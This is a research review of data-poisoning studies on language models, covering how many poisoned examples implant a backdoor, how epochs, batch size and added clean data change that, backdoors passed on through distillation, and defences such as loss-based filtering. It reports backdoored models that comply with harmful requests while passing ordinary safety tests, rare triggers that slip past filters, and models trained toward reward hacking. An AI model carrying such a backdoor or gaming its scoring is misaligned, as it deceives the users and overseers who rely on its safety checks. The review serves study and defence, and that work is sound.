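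Later fine-tuning experiments support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, but their thresholds differ widely. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to answer triggered requests with a single word of agreement. With more than about 50 poisoned examples, nearly all triggered answers contained that word. The threshold was similar for both model sizes and for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

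A more complicated behaviour took many more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor in an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. The backdoor made the agent take an extra action that the user had not requested. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate of 90%, and success became common only from about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data did not predict success.

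Near the threshold, the outcome also depends on chance. Pallakonda and colleagues ran one setting four times with different random seeds, and the attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The training loss was almost identical in all four runs, so it could not be used to tell which models had learned the backdoor.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Training | Clean data | Poisoned examples needed | Criterion for success |
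|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Between 100 and 250 | Perplexity rises by more than 50 |
| Souly and colleagues | Switching language | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | About 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 | More than 80% of triggered prompts |
| Tan and colleagues | One word of agreement | Fine-tuning, 1 and 8 billion parameters | About 1,000 to 10,000 examples | About 50 | Nearly all triggered prompts |
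| Pallakonda and colleagues | Extra action by an agent | Fine-tuning, 4 billion parameters | 795 to 3,181 examples | 750 to 1,000 | At least 90% of triggered prompts |

The number 250 therefore applies only to one behaviour and one way of training. Anthropic limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted 250 documents in pretraining data to create an agent backdoor, but it never worked in the post-trained models.

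### Would 250 documents be enough for a much larger model?

The main experiment can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of clean data, because both grew together. The number of poisoned documents needed could have stayed nearly constant because the larger models' better memory roughly offset the dilution from extra clean data. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that larger models may be more vulnerable if clean data weakens the backdoor even slightly.

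*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) supports the claim about model size. It reports that, in fine-tuning, a model with 7 billion parameters needed substantially fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion from the same family. Tan and colleagues saw little difference between 1 and 8 billion parameters, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

There is less evidence about the effect of clean data alone in pretraining than in fine-tuning. In the runs from scratch, the only direct test compared 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models trained on half, exactly and double the compute-optimal amount of data, and this fourfold range made little difference to the backdoor. But in the Hubble models of Wei and colleagues, a fivefold increase in data weakened memorization, most visibly for texts with few copies. A similar effect on backdoors might appear only when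 the number of poisoned examples is close to the threshold, and the from-scratch backdoor runs included no counts between 100 and 250.

The range also stops well short of current practice. None of the 72 models received more than 40 clean tokens per parameter. Meta trained the smallest of its original Llama 3 models on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, and on 58 times as much text as the study's 13-billion-parameter model. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered through those 15 trillion tokens, the model would see one every 60 billion tokens on average, compared with one every billion in Souly and colleagues' largest run. Such a model could need more than 250, but the number can't be calculated from the published results.

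The team also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, but they ran a small simulation in which they taught poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had trained on 90 or 180 poisoned examples, 50 to 100 of these corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 or more brought the attack success rate below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples brought the success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions.

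The defender's job was easier in this simulation than it would usually be, because the corrective examples targeted the planted behaviour directly. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may have no such examples. But ordinary safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so it might weaken a backdoor that makes them comply.

### Poisoning that does depend on the rate

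The finding about counts applies to backdoors, and other kinds of damage from poisoned data do grow with the rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random poison worsened a model's predictions of clean text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed

increase ≈ *C* × *ε*ᵃ

where *ε* is the poisoned share of the training data, and *C* and *a* depend on the size of the model and the length of training. They planted no backdoor, and they used higher rates of poison than studies of backdoors usually do.

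An attacker may also want to change a model's opinions for every user, without any trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Victoria Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one of two competing names and measured how often the model preferred it. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 3 percentage points when the comments made up 0.001% of the training tokens, by 9.5 points at 0.01%, and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. The effect grew with the share of planted comments, without a sudden threshold like those in the fine-tuning experiments.

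The trigger may explain the difference. If a phrase appears nowhere in the clean data, every text that contains it is poisoned, however large the corpus is. Clean text can still weaken the association by changing the same parameters, but it contains no normal continuations of the trigger. If the poison instead promotes an opinion about a well-known product or person, a larger corpus will usually contain more clean texts about the same subject, and these train the model towards other responses.

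## Can extra epochs make a few poisoned examples enough?

Suppose an attacker gets 50 poisoned documents into a dataset, and the developer trains on it for five epochs. That gives 250 exposures to poison, as many as one epoch with 250 different poisoned documents. If only the exposure count mattered, the extra epochs would make up for the documents the attacker lacked.

A fair test would keep the clean data and the number of gradient steps the same, and compare 250 different poisoned documents with 50 that each appear five times. No published study appears to have done this. Several studies have trained on a fixed set of poisoned examples for more epochs. They show whether repetition strengthens a backdoor, but not whether repeating examples works as well as adding new ones.

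### Backdoors that appear only after several epochs

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The poisoned examples taught the model to label negative texts as positive when they contained a particular phrase. The model made this error on 21.4% of test texts containing the phrase after two epochs, and on 92.8% after ten. Most of the increase came between the third and sixth epochs.

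Even five poisoned examples can be enough in some conditions. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (2025), Chenyu Wang, Zhou Yang and colleagues trained three small models to describe what a piece of code does. When 5 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned, two of the models almost never produced the planted description during the first three epochs, but produced it much more often in later ones. With 500 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time after one epoch.

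The third model learned the backdoor and then partly lost it. For one type of trigger, its attack success rate fell from over 90% after four epochs (20 exposures) to about 25% after ten (50 exposures). Chenyu Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to memorize the five examples whole and no longer recognized the trigger in unfamiliar code. If so, repetition can eventually weaken a backdoor. *BadLingual* (2025) describes a similar "backdoor overfitting", which set in after fewer than 500 training steps for one trigger and more than 2,000 for others.

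These code models trained on one example at a time, which favours the attacker. With 10 poisoned examples, the average attack success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at 32. Ten examples scattered among 10,000 nearly always land in different batches, so the number of separate gradient steps on poison, which Souly and colleagues suspect is what matters, was almost the same. But each poisoned example now shared its step with 31 clean ones. (The larger batches also left the models worse at their ordinary task, so part of the drop may reflect less training overall.)

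Extra epochs don't always help the attacker much. *PoisonBench* (2024) tested a 9-billion-parameter model that had barely responded to an attack meant to make it mention certain names. Training it for up to five epochs instead of one raised the frequency of those names by less than 10%, and the increase wasn't steady.

### Ten triggered prompts and a backdoored teacher

Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, found a much longer delay. They studied on-policy distillation, a form of post-training in which a student model learns from a teacher model. The student writes its own answer to a prompt. The teacher then assigns a probability to the student's choice at each position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Developers have begun using this method to make models refuse harmful requests.

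The teachers had a backdoor that made them comply with 88% or 94% of harmful requests, depending on the teacher's size, when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, they refused nearly all harmful requests. The students started without the backdoor and trained on 1,000 clean prompts and between 10 and 100 prompts containing the trigger. Luo and colleagues then gave each student harmful requests from five test sets and had a separate safety model judge the answers. Their attack success rate is the share of triggered requests that received a harmful answer, averaged over the five sets.

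The table shows the results with 10 triggered prompts.

| Teacher → student (parameters) | After 8 epochs | After 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion → 3 billion | 2.4% | about 67% |
| 7 billion → 7 billion | 1.4% | 27% |
| 3 billion → 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion → 3 billion | 0.8% | near zero |

With 10 prompts, the backdoor transferred only to students of the same size as their teacher. It also transferred to students of other sizes when there were more prompts. With 30 prompts, the backdoor rate in the 1.5-billion-parameter student rose from 0.8% after eight epochs to 81% after sixteen.

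Before distillation, the 3-billion-parameter student gave harmful answers to about a third of harmful requests, with or without the trigger. Distillation cut this to a few percent on requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have made the student look much safer while it was acquiring the backdoor.

### Why did the backdoor take so long to appear?

The student gets direct feedback only on tokens it already rates as likely, which in the main experiments were its 16 most probable tokens at each position. A student that has learned to refuse assigns very little probability to the words that would begin a compliant answer, so the teacher's higher probability for those words has little effect on its training.

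Luo and colleagues show this by splitting the update to a token's score into two parts:

update for token *u* = *a*(*u*) − *p*(*u*) × *A*

Here *a*(*u*) is the weight from the teacher's feedback on *u*, and is zero if *u* is not among the selected tokens. The student's current probability for *u* is *p*(*u*), and *A* is the sum of the weights of all the selected tokens. Suppose the selected tokens all belong to refusals and the teacher's feedback on them is negative, so that *A* is −1. An unselected token with a probability of one in 10,000 then gets a push of 0.0001. It may need many such pushes before it enters the top 16 and gets direct feedback, and ten triggered prompts provide few per epoch.

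To check this explanation, the team measured how often the student's most likely token matched the teacher's on triggered prompts. In the 3-billion-parameter pair with 10 triggered prompts, agreement rose slowly for eight epochs and then quickly, along with the attack success rate. This fits the explanation but only weakly supports it, because a student acquiring the teacher's backdoor will agree with the teacher more often on triggered prompts whatever caused the delay. The measurement also used only the top token, while the explanation concerns the top 16.

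The team's mitigation, Lazy Defense, gives the student feedback on just the one token it actually wrote, and limits the strength of that feedback:

feedback = log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability), cut off at −*τ* and +*τ*

The limit *τ* applies to every token of every answer, so the developer doesn't need to know the trigger or find the poisoned prompts. For the 3-billion-parameter pair with 30 triggered prompts, the attack success rate after eight epochs was 66% with feedback on 16 tokens, 36% with unlimited feedback on one token, and 14% with limited feedback. After twelve epochs, the rates were 73%, 67% and 48%. With 50 triggered prompts, all three methods were between 67% and 70% by then. The defence therefore delays the backdoor but doesn't prevent it, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when to stop training.

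A similar threshold appears in models that process images. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) reports that distillation passed on a visual backdoor only after enough poisoned data and training steps. The point at which the backdoor emerged varied much more between random seeds than its final strength did.

### Would ordinary training behave the same way?

The ten-prompt result from distillation is hard to apply to ordinary fine-tuning, where a poisoned example includes the planted answer. Training on that example raises the answer's probability from the first exposure, however low it was at the start. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore has no direct counterpart to the long delay in distillation before the student gives the right words appreciable probability.

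The triggered prompts in the distillation experiment also contained no answers. The student generated a new answer in each epoch, so it trained on the same ten prompts with different answers. The feedback came from a teacher whose backdoor already worked on many kinds of request. Ten poisoned texts with fixed answers would give a model far less to generalize from, and could produce the overfitting seen in the code models.

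The published figures allow a rough comparison at equal exposure counts, which Luo and colleagues don't make, and it suggests that exposure count alone doesn't determine the attack success rate. In the 3-billion-parameter pair, 10 triggered prompts for 12 epochs and 30 for 4 epochs both give 120 exposures, but the attack success rate was 44.7% in the first case and 2.2% in the second. This doesn't show that repeating a few prompts works better than using more distinct ones, because the student in the first case had also done about three times as much training in total, which gave it more time to move towards the teacher. With the 1.5-billion-parameter student, 30 prompts for 12 epochs (360 exposures) and 50 for 8 epochs (400 exposures) gave almost the same result, 18.8% and 20.1%.

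### Do models learn poison faster than clean data?

Early research suggested that image classifiers hardly need extra epochs to learn poisoned examples. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tested nine ways of poisoning 10% of a standard collection of small photographs. The loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones in every case, and in six cases the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. It fell even faster when the poisoning rate was higher. The paper's defence therefore picks out the 1% of images with the lowest loss early in training, and later trains the model to unlearn them. *BackdoorBench* (2024) also found that the loss fell faster on poisoned images in most cases.

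Studies of language models found the opposite. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, proposed stopping training early as a defence, though this lowers accuracy somewhat. Wan and colleagues likewise found that their model learned the poison more slowly than the clean examples, so they removed the examples with the *highest* loss. After two epochs, deleting 6.3% of the data removed half the poison. After six epochs, the model had learned the poison too, and removing half of it would have required deleting 53.2% of the data.

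The amount of poison probably explains much of the disagreement. Poisoning 10% of the photograph collection's 50,000 training images gives 5,000 poisoned images, or 10,000 exposures over two epochs. Two epochs in the language experiment gave 200. A backdoor that takes two epochs to learn in one dataset may therefore have needed far more exposures than one that takes six epochs in another. The image classifiers also began with no training, so they took a long time to learn the clean task, whereas the language model had already learned most of what it needed for its own. Developers can't reliably treat a low or high loss as a sign of poison unless they know roughly how much poison there is.

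### Repeated examples or different ones?

Since a backdoor has to work on new inputs, different poisoned examples may well strengthen it more than repeats of the same ones. In *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, Zhenting Wang, Zhizhi Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a backdoor as the memorization of an element that many texts share, such as a word, phrase, sentence structure or style, rather than of one whole text. In their account, the backdoor gets stronger as more training examples contain the element.

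They support this with a standard result from learning theory. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*,

error on new triggered texts < error on the poisoned training examples + √[(ln *d* + ln(1/*δ*)) ÷ 2*n*]

Here "error" means failing to produce the planted response, *n* is the number of poisoned examples, and *d* is the number of different models that training could produce. Going from 50 poisoned examples to 250 divides the last term by √5, or about 2.2. Training for five epochs on the same 50 examples can reduce the error on them, but *n* stays at 50 because the result assumes that each example is an independent sample. Applying the result to epochs is an inference. The formula can indicate only the direction of an effect, because for a model with 100 million parameters the last term is in the thousands, while the error can't exceed 1.

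The team varied the number of poisoned examples but not the number of epochs. They trained BERT, a small language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. With 25 or fewer poisoned sentences out of 6,920, the attack success rate stayed below 50%. With about 59 poisoned sentences (0.85%), the success rate was 89%.

Better evidence for variety comes from Wan and colleagues, who held the number of poisoned examples at 756 and changed only how many tasks they came from. The poison was meant to make the model fail at any task when the trigger appeared. When the poison covered two tasks, the trigger lowered the model's score on unfamiliar tasks by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1-point drop in a model without poison. With 36 tasks, the drop was between 42.9 and 46.0 points. The experiment doesn't settle the question of 50 against 250, because even the two-task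 version contained hundreds of examples and the test required the backdoor to spread to new tasks.

The choice of examples matters most when there are few. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, some random selections of 22 poisoned examples produced an effective backdoor and others did not. Training for more epochs would not fill the gaps in a poor selection. A small set may also leave it unclear which feature is the trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that similar clean examples can remove this ambiguity.

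Training on 50 poisoned documents five times is therefore probably more effective than training on them once, but less effective than training once on 250 different ones. The gap between the 50 repeated documents and the 250 different ones should be smaller the more varied the contexts in which the 50 show the trigger. This is a judgement from indirect evidence, almost all of it from post-training.

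### What can a one-epoch test miss?

A one-epoch test can miss a backdoor that would appear after ten epochs on the same dataset. The threshold from Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, where 100 poisoned documents failed to implant a backdoor and 250 succeeded, has the same limitation. A developer who trained for four epochs on a corpus containing 100 poisoned documents would expose the model to them 400 times in total, and nobody has published a test of whether that is enough.

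Filters that look for common elements have a related weakness because they can miss rare triggers. Zhenting Wang and colleagues propose a defence that lists every element found in more than 0.5% of the training examples and adds each one to texts that lack it. If an element makes the trained model give the same label at least 85% of the time, the defence deletes all the examples containing it and retrains the model. Across 12 combinations of dataset and attack, this cut the average attack success rate from 93% to 11% and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The team considered attacks with very little poison and judged that they would fail anyway. But they didn't vary the number of epochs, and the five poisoned examples in the code experiment made up only 0.05% of the data, a tenth of the filter's threshold. Extra epochs strengthened that backdoor without making its trigger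 more common in the dataset.

Testing only the final model can also be misleading. The code model that partly lost its backdoor would have looked much less vulnerable after ten epochs than after four, so a developer who tested only the ten-epoch version but released the four-epoch one would have underestimated the backdoor.

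## Does adding clean data weaken a backdoor?

Adding clean data can weaken a backdoor, but it often makes little difference and can even create a backdoor that the poisoned examples wouldn't produce alone. Souly and colleagues found that a hundredfold increase in clean data barely changed a backdoor planted in fine-tuning. Clarke and colleagues found poisoned examples that had an effect only when mixed with clean ones. They call this homeopathic learning, after the mistaken belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

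### Poison that works only when diluted

The main experiment used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that doesn't visibly contain it. The team told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers. These prompts all contained the same first name, which served as the trigger. A filter kept only answers that were plain lists of integers, so no training example contained a German word. The clean examples were lists that the same model wrote without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or no name.

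The team then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B for ten epochs and tested them on conversational prompts, such as a request for a short story. After training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the model gave no German answers, even when the prompt contained the trigger. After training on the same 5,000 examples and 100,000 clean ones, it answered 72.0% of triggered prompts in German and all prompts without the trigger in English.

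A larger dataset also means more gradient steps, so Clarke and colleagues checked whether longer training could explain the result. They trained the model on the 5,000 poisoned examples for as many steps as the largest mixture had taken, and it still gave no German answers. Training on 100,000 different poisoned examples produced German in at most 4.0% of answers, about as often with names the model had never seen in training as with the trigger. (They ran these checks only for the largest mixture, not for smaller amounts of clean data.)

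Removing the trigger names from every example eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tested, including some where the rate had been above 90%. The effect of clean data also appeared in Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, whose rate of German answers rose from 0% to 98.7%. It appeared with a different trait too, a preference for owls, which rose by 0.4 percentage points without clean data and by 49.8 points with 100,000 clean examples.

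### How much poison and how much clean data?

Clean data helped the attacker only up to a point. Clarke and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The German rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and was zero when the examples were all clean or all poisoned. In a second set of runs with newly generated data, the rate at 30% poison was 36.7%, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

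The backdoor also required a minimum number of poisoned examples, no matter how much clean data there was. The next table shows the results with 100,000 clean examples.

| Poisoned examples | German answers to triggered prompts |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18% |
| 650 | 33% |
| 1,500 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 72% |

These runs used batches of 128 examples, so with 500 poisoned examples, each batch contained 0.64 poisoned examples on average. With batches of 16, 32 or 64, the same 500 examples never produced the behaviour, although training took more steps. With batches of 256, two of three runs reached 24%. This is the opposite of the result for code models, where small batches favoured the attacker. The number of gradient steps that include poison therefore can't always predict success, because smaller batches spread the poison over at least as many steps.

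With 500 poisoned examples, more clean data weakened the backdoor. The best rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean examples, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the best rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% for every amount of clean data the team tried, up to 400,000 examples.

With enough poisoned examples, a model could learn the backdoor without any clean data. Gemma did so with about 50,000, and with 200,000 it answered every triggered prompt in German. Qwen3-8B had not learned the backdoor from 100,000 poisoned examples alone.

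One comparison comes close to testing repeated poison against different poison. Training for ten epochs on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples gave average German rates of 72.0% and 76.7% in two sets of runs. Training for one epoch on 50,000 poisoned and a million clean examples, all different, gave 84.0%. The numbers of exposures and steps were almost the same, so repeating examples ten times worked nearly as well as using ten times as many. But the clean examples were repeated too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeating the poison. Both datasets also had far more poison than the minimum, and repetition might work less well near that minimum.

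All these experiments with language models used fine-tuning, mostly with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. When all of Gemma's parameters were trained instead, the model learned the backdoor but later lost it completely in six of nine runs. None of the experiments tested pretraining.

### Which clean data has this effect?

The effect appeared only when some of the clean examples resembled the poison, and it weakened when fewer did. When Clarke and colleagues replaced half of the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. Replacing all of the lists lowered the rate to zero.

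In another experiment, adding clean data strengthened a backdoor. Earlier research had found that training a model to name birds by obsolete names can make it answer unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues put a trigger in 600 such examples and added up to 20,000 clean examples with current bird names. Adding the clean examples raised the share of triggered prompts that Qwen3-8B answered with the 19th-century persona from 8.1% to 71.9%. Clean examples with the modern names of the same birds strengthened the backdoor more than those with names of other birds, while general instruction data had almost no effect.

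The persona rates are probably too high. A language model judged the answers. When a person checked 220 of the answers it had counted as positive for Gemma, only 55.5% had a coherent 19th-century persona. The control for extra training was also weaker than in the German experiment. It used 100 poisoned examples instead of 600, so it didn't show what longer training on the 600 alone would do.

Clarke and colleagues studied harmful behaviour and avoided the problem of extra steps by using 970 examples in every training set. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing it properly. These examples came with an inoculation prompt, an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour so that the model won't show it without the instruction. When all 970 examples were poisoned, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general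 questions under the inoculation prompt. When only 194 were poisoned and the rest were clean, it did so for 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt the rate was 4.5%, close to the untrained model's 4.3%.

This effect was fairly small, and the team reported each run at its worst epoch, which raises the rates slightly. General instruction data produced part of the effect, with a rate of 9.7%, but mathematics problems produced none. The effect was larger in another experiment, which used number lists from a deliberately misaligned teacher. The rate of misaligned answers to triggered prompts reached 74.6% with a mixture of poisoned and clean lists, versus 13.5% with poisoned lists alone.

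The effect also appeared in a small network that recognized handwritten digits. The team trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and wrongly labelled as 7. They then tested it on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned. The network classified 9.8% of these test images as 7. When the further training also included 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, that rose to 60.5%. The backdoor spread more to new digits even though the network saw each poisoned image fewer times. Every run took 1,500 steps, so adding the clean images cut those exposures from about 38 to about 8.

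The amount of clean data made little difference to whether the backdoor formed, but it greatly affected how often the behaviour appeared without the trigger. On the digits 0 to 4, the network learned from the poison alone to call patched images 7, but it also called 83.5% of *unpatched* images 7. Clean images removed most of these errors. Pallakonda and colleagues found the same pattern in their tool-using agents. Among the runs that learned the backdoor, the agent took the extra action on at most 2% of untriggered requests in 31 of the 36 runs with at least as many clean as poisoned examples, but in only 7 of the 27 with more poisoned than clean examples.

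### A two-feature explanation

Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data helps the model learn which feature is associated with the trait. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). Suppose a program predicts the strength of the trait by adding up a weight for each feature present. The correct prediction is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one.

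| Weight on the task | Weight on the trigger | Prediction for task and trigger | Prediction for task alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three pairs of weights fit the poisoned examples perfectly, so no amount of poisoned data can distinguish them. Only the last pair also fits the clean examples.

With poisoned examples alone, the program's choice depends on which weights are cheapest. Ridge regression is a standard method that adds a penalty for large weights, which here represents the tendency of fine-tuning to keep a model close to its starting point. The program chooses the task weight *t* and the trigger weight *g* that minimize

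*P* × (1 − *t* − *g*)² + *C* × *t*² + *a* × *t*² + *c* × *g*²

where *P* and *C* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *a* and *c* set the penalties. Clarke and colleagues assume that *c* is much larger than *a*, because a model represents a whole task more strongly than a single name and can attach the trait to the task with a smaller change. The best trigger weight is then

*g* = 1 ÷ [1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *C*)]

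The next table uses their illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples.

| Clean examples | Weight on the task | Weight on the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

A conversational question contains the name but no list of numbers, so the predicted strength of the trait equals the trigger weight alone. It rises from 3% of the full trait to 76%, even though no poisoned examples are added. The constants were chosen for illustration, so the closeness to the measured 72% is not evidence for the theory. If the clean examples only partly resemble the poisoned task, each counts as a fraction of an example in *C*. Unrelated examples count as zero and do not change the weights.

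Measurements of the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer) before and after training agree with this account. Training on 100,000 poisoned examples alone shifted the activations slightly towards those of a model told to speak German, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. Training on a mixture shifted them about six times as far when the trigger was present, and hardly at all when it was absent.

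The theory does not explain three of the results. It predicts that poisoned examples alone can never have much effect, but Gemma learned the backdoor from them when there were enough. It doesn't model batches, so it can't explain why scarce poisoned examples failed to implant the backdoor when batches were small. It also predicts that adding both poisoned and clean examples strengthens the backdoor, but with the misaligned teacher, 150,000 of each produced a backdoor rate of 26%, while 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples produced 70%.

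As the amount of clean data, *C*, grows, the last term in the formula approaches zero and the trigger weight approaches 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*P*). This limit depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their rate. This prediction matches the pattern that Souly and colleagues found.

### Why does dilution weaken memorized text more than backdoors?

Adding clean data weakened the memorization of text in the Hubble models of Wei and colleagues, but it hardly changed the number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed to create a backdoor. The clearest effects of clean data appeared with far fewer exposures than a backdoor needs, so these results conflict less than they seem to. The next table compares the average number of training tokens between exposures.

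| Experiment | Exposures | Training tokens | Average gap in tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million parameters | 250 | 12 billion | 48 million | Backdoor works |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 260 billion | 1 billion | Backdoor works |
| Wei and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 256 | 500 billion | 2 billion | Loss identifies the text perfectly |
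| Wei and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 16 | 500 billion | 31 billion | Loss often identifies it (AUC 0.73) |
| Wei and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 4 | 500 billion | 125 billion | Loss barely identifies it (AUC 0.56) |

Both the backdoor and the memorized text survived in the largest corpus with about 250 exposures. Dilution might still affect them differently for five plausible reasons, and researchers have tested some of these better than others.

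A measure close to its maximum can't show that a memory has become slightly weaker. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, models of every size answered test questions with about 96% accuracy after 144 exposures, but accuracy after four exposures varied widely. Backdoors may behave similarly. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama fine-tuning runs gives an attack success rate of about 86% with 50 poisoned examples, whether the dataset has 1,000 or 100,000 examples. With 15 poisoned examples, it gives 42% for the smaller dataset and 26% for the larger. Clean data may therefore noticeably weaken a backdoor that the model has only partly learned.

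Saturation probably isn't the whole explanation, since Souly and colleagues saw similar progress at different model sizes even while the pretraining backdoors were still forming. The formula they fitted to the Pythia runs doesn't depend on the amount of clean data.

**Different ranges of corpus size** are a weak explanation if only the amount of text is considered. Wei and colleagues trained their 8B model on 12.5 and 62.5 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues trained models of two smaller sizes on a similar range, 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, and saw little change in the backdoor. The gaps between exposures differed much more. In every backdoor run with 250 documents, the gaps were short enough that, by Chang and colleagues' estimates, the gain from one exposure would have lasted until the next. For a Hubble text with only four copies, the gain would often have disappeared first.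 A much larger corpus could therefore weaken backdoors too, by spreading the exposures further apart, but this is a conjecture.

Hu and colleagues give another reason not to extend the near-constant poison count too far. In their agent backdoor experiment, a model trained at a poisoning rate of 0.1% produced the planted action at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of triggered prompts after post-training. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, this happened on at most 1.4% of prompts. They ran each setting only once, and lowering the rate in the same corpus also reduces the total amount of poison, so these runs don't show whether the rate or the count caused the drop.

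A larger model memorizes better, which can offset the effect of a larger corpus, as Bordt and colleagues found for memorized questions. This could explain the main pretraining result for backdoors, where model and corpus grew together, but not the fine-tuning results, where the model stayed the same. Researchers have barely tested this explanation for backdoors in pretraining.

Hubble's texts were exact copies, while the poisoned documents had different contents and shared a trigger. That variety might make what a model learns more durable. Chang and colleagues found that the gains from paraphrases faded slightly more slowly than those from exact copies. Shilov and colleagues showed that models combine what similar texts have in common. In their experiment, ten versions of a passage, each with about a third of its tokens replaced, made the original easier to detect (AUC 0.68) than one exact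 copy did (0.59). But neither experiment compared corpora of different sizes, and Wei and colleagues trained Hubble's paraphrase models only on the smaller corpus, so this explanation remains a conjecture. Clarke and colleagues got similar results from repeated and different examples, which is weak evidence against it.

**A trigger that clean data never contradicts.** The regression gives an idea of how much it could matter that clean data never shows the trigger followed by ordinary text. Suppose that a share *r* of the clean examples contains the trigger but not the trait. Leaving the task weight aside, the trigger weight becomes

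*g* = *P* ÷ (*P* + *c* + *r* × *C*)

With 1,500 poisoned examples and *c* = 1,500, the weight is 0.5 regardless of the amount of clean data if no clean examples contain the trigger (*r* = 0). If one clean example in 1,000 contains it, the weight is 0.48 with 100,000 clean examples and 0.12 with 10 million. So when the trigger also occurs in clean text, the weight depends on the poisoned share of the dataset once the dataset is large enough.

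An experiment on risky financial advice supports this explanation. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of such advice without a trigger, and 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 clean examples cut this to 3.4% to 6.4%, about the same as the original model. When they added a trigger to the poisoned examples and used the same clean data, 49% to 54% of answers to triggered prompts were misaligned. That trigger was a request for bad behaviour, which may have raised the rate. But a meaningless tag also worked, with rates of 39% to 44% from 6,000 poisoned examples.

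Theory suggests that a distinctive trigger helps a backdoor survive added clean data, but it doesn't imply that only the number of poisoned examples matters. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a small classifier in which clean inputs also vary randomly in the trigger's direction. If the classifier can't learn new features, an attacker who cuts the poisoned share by a factor of 100 needs a trigger 10 times as strong. If it can, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong, because the classifier develops a feature that detects it. This may help explain why neural networks learn rare triggers so well. A backdoor with a trigger of fixed strength would still fail if the poisoned share were low enough.

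A model can also forget a backdoor even when no clean data contradicts its trigger. Jagielski and colleagues' language model forgot random strings even though the clean data contained no competing continuations. The regression leaves out this forgetting because its penalty stays the same however long training lasts. With weight decay, a longer run applies the decay more times, so the result would again depend on the rate. *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) simulated 10,000 separate memories that grew with each exposure and shrank at regular intervals. At first, longer training formed memories of rarer and rarer patterns, but eventually the steady forgetting limited how rare a pattern could be and still be remembered.

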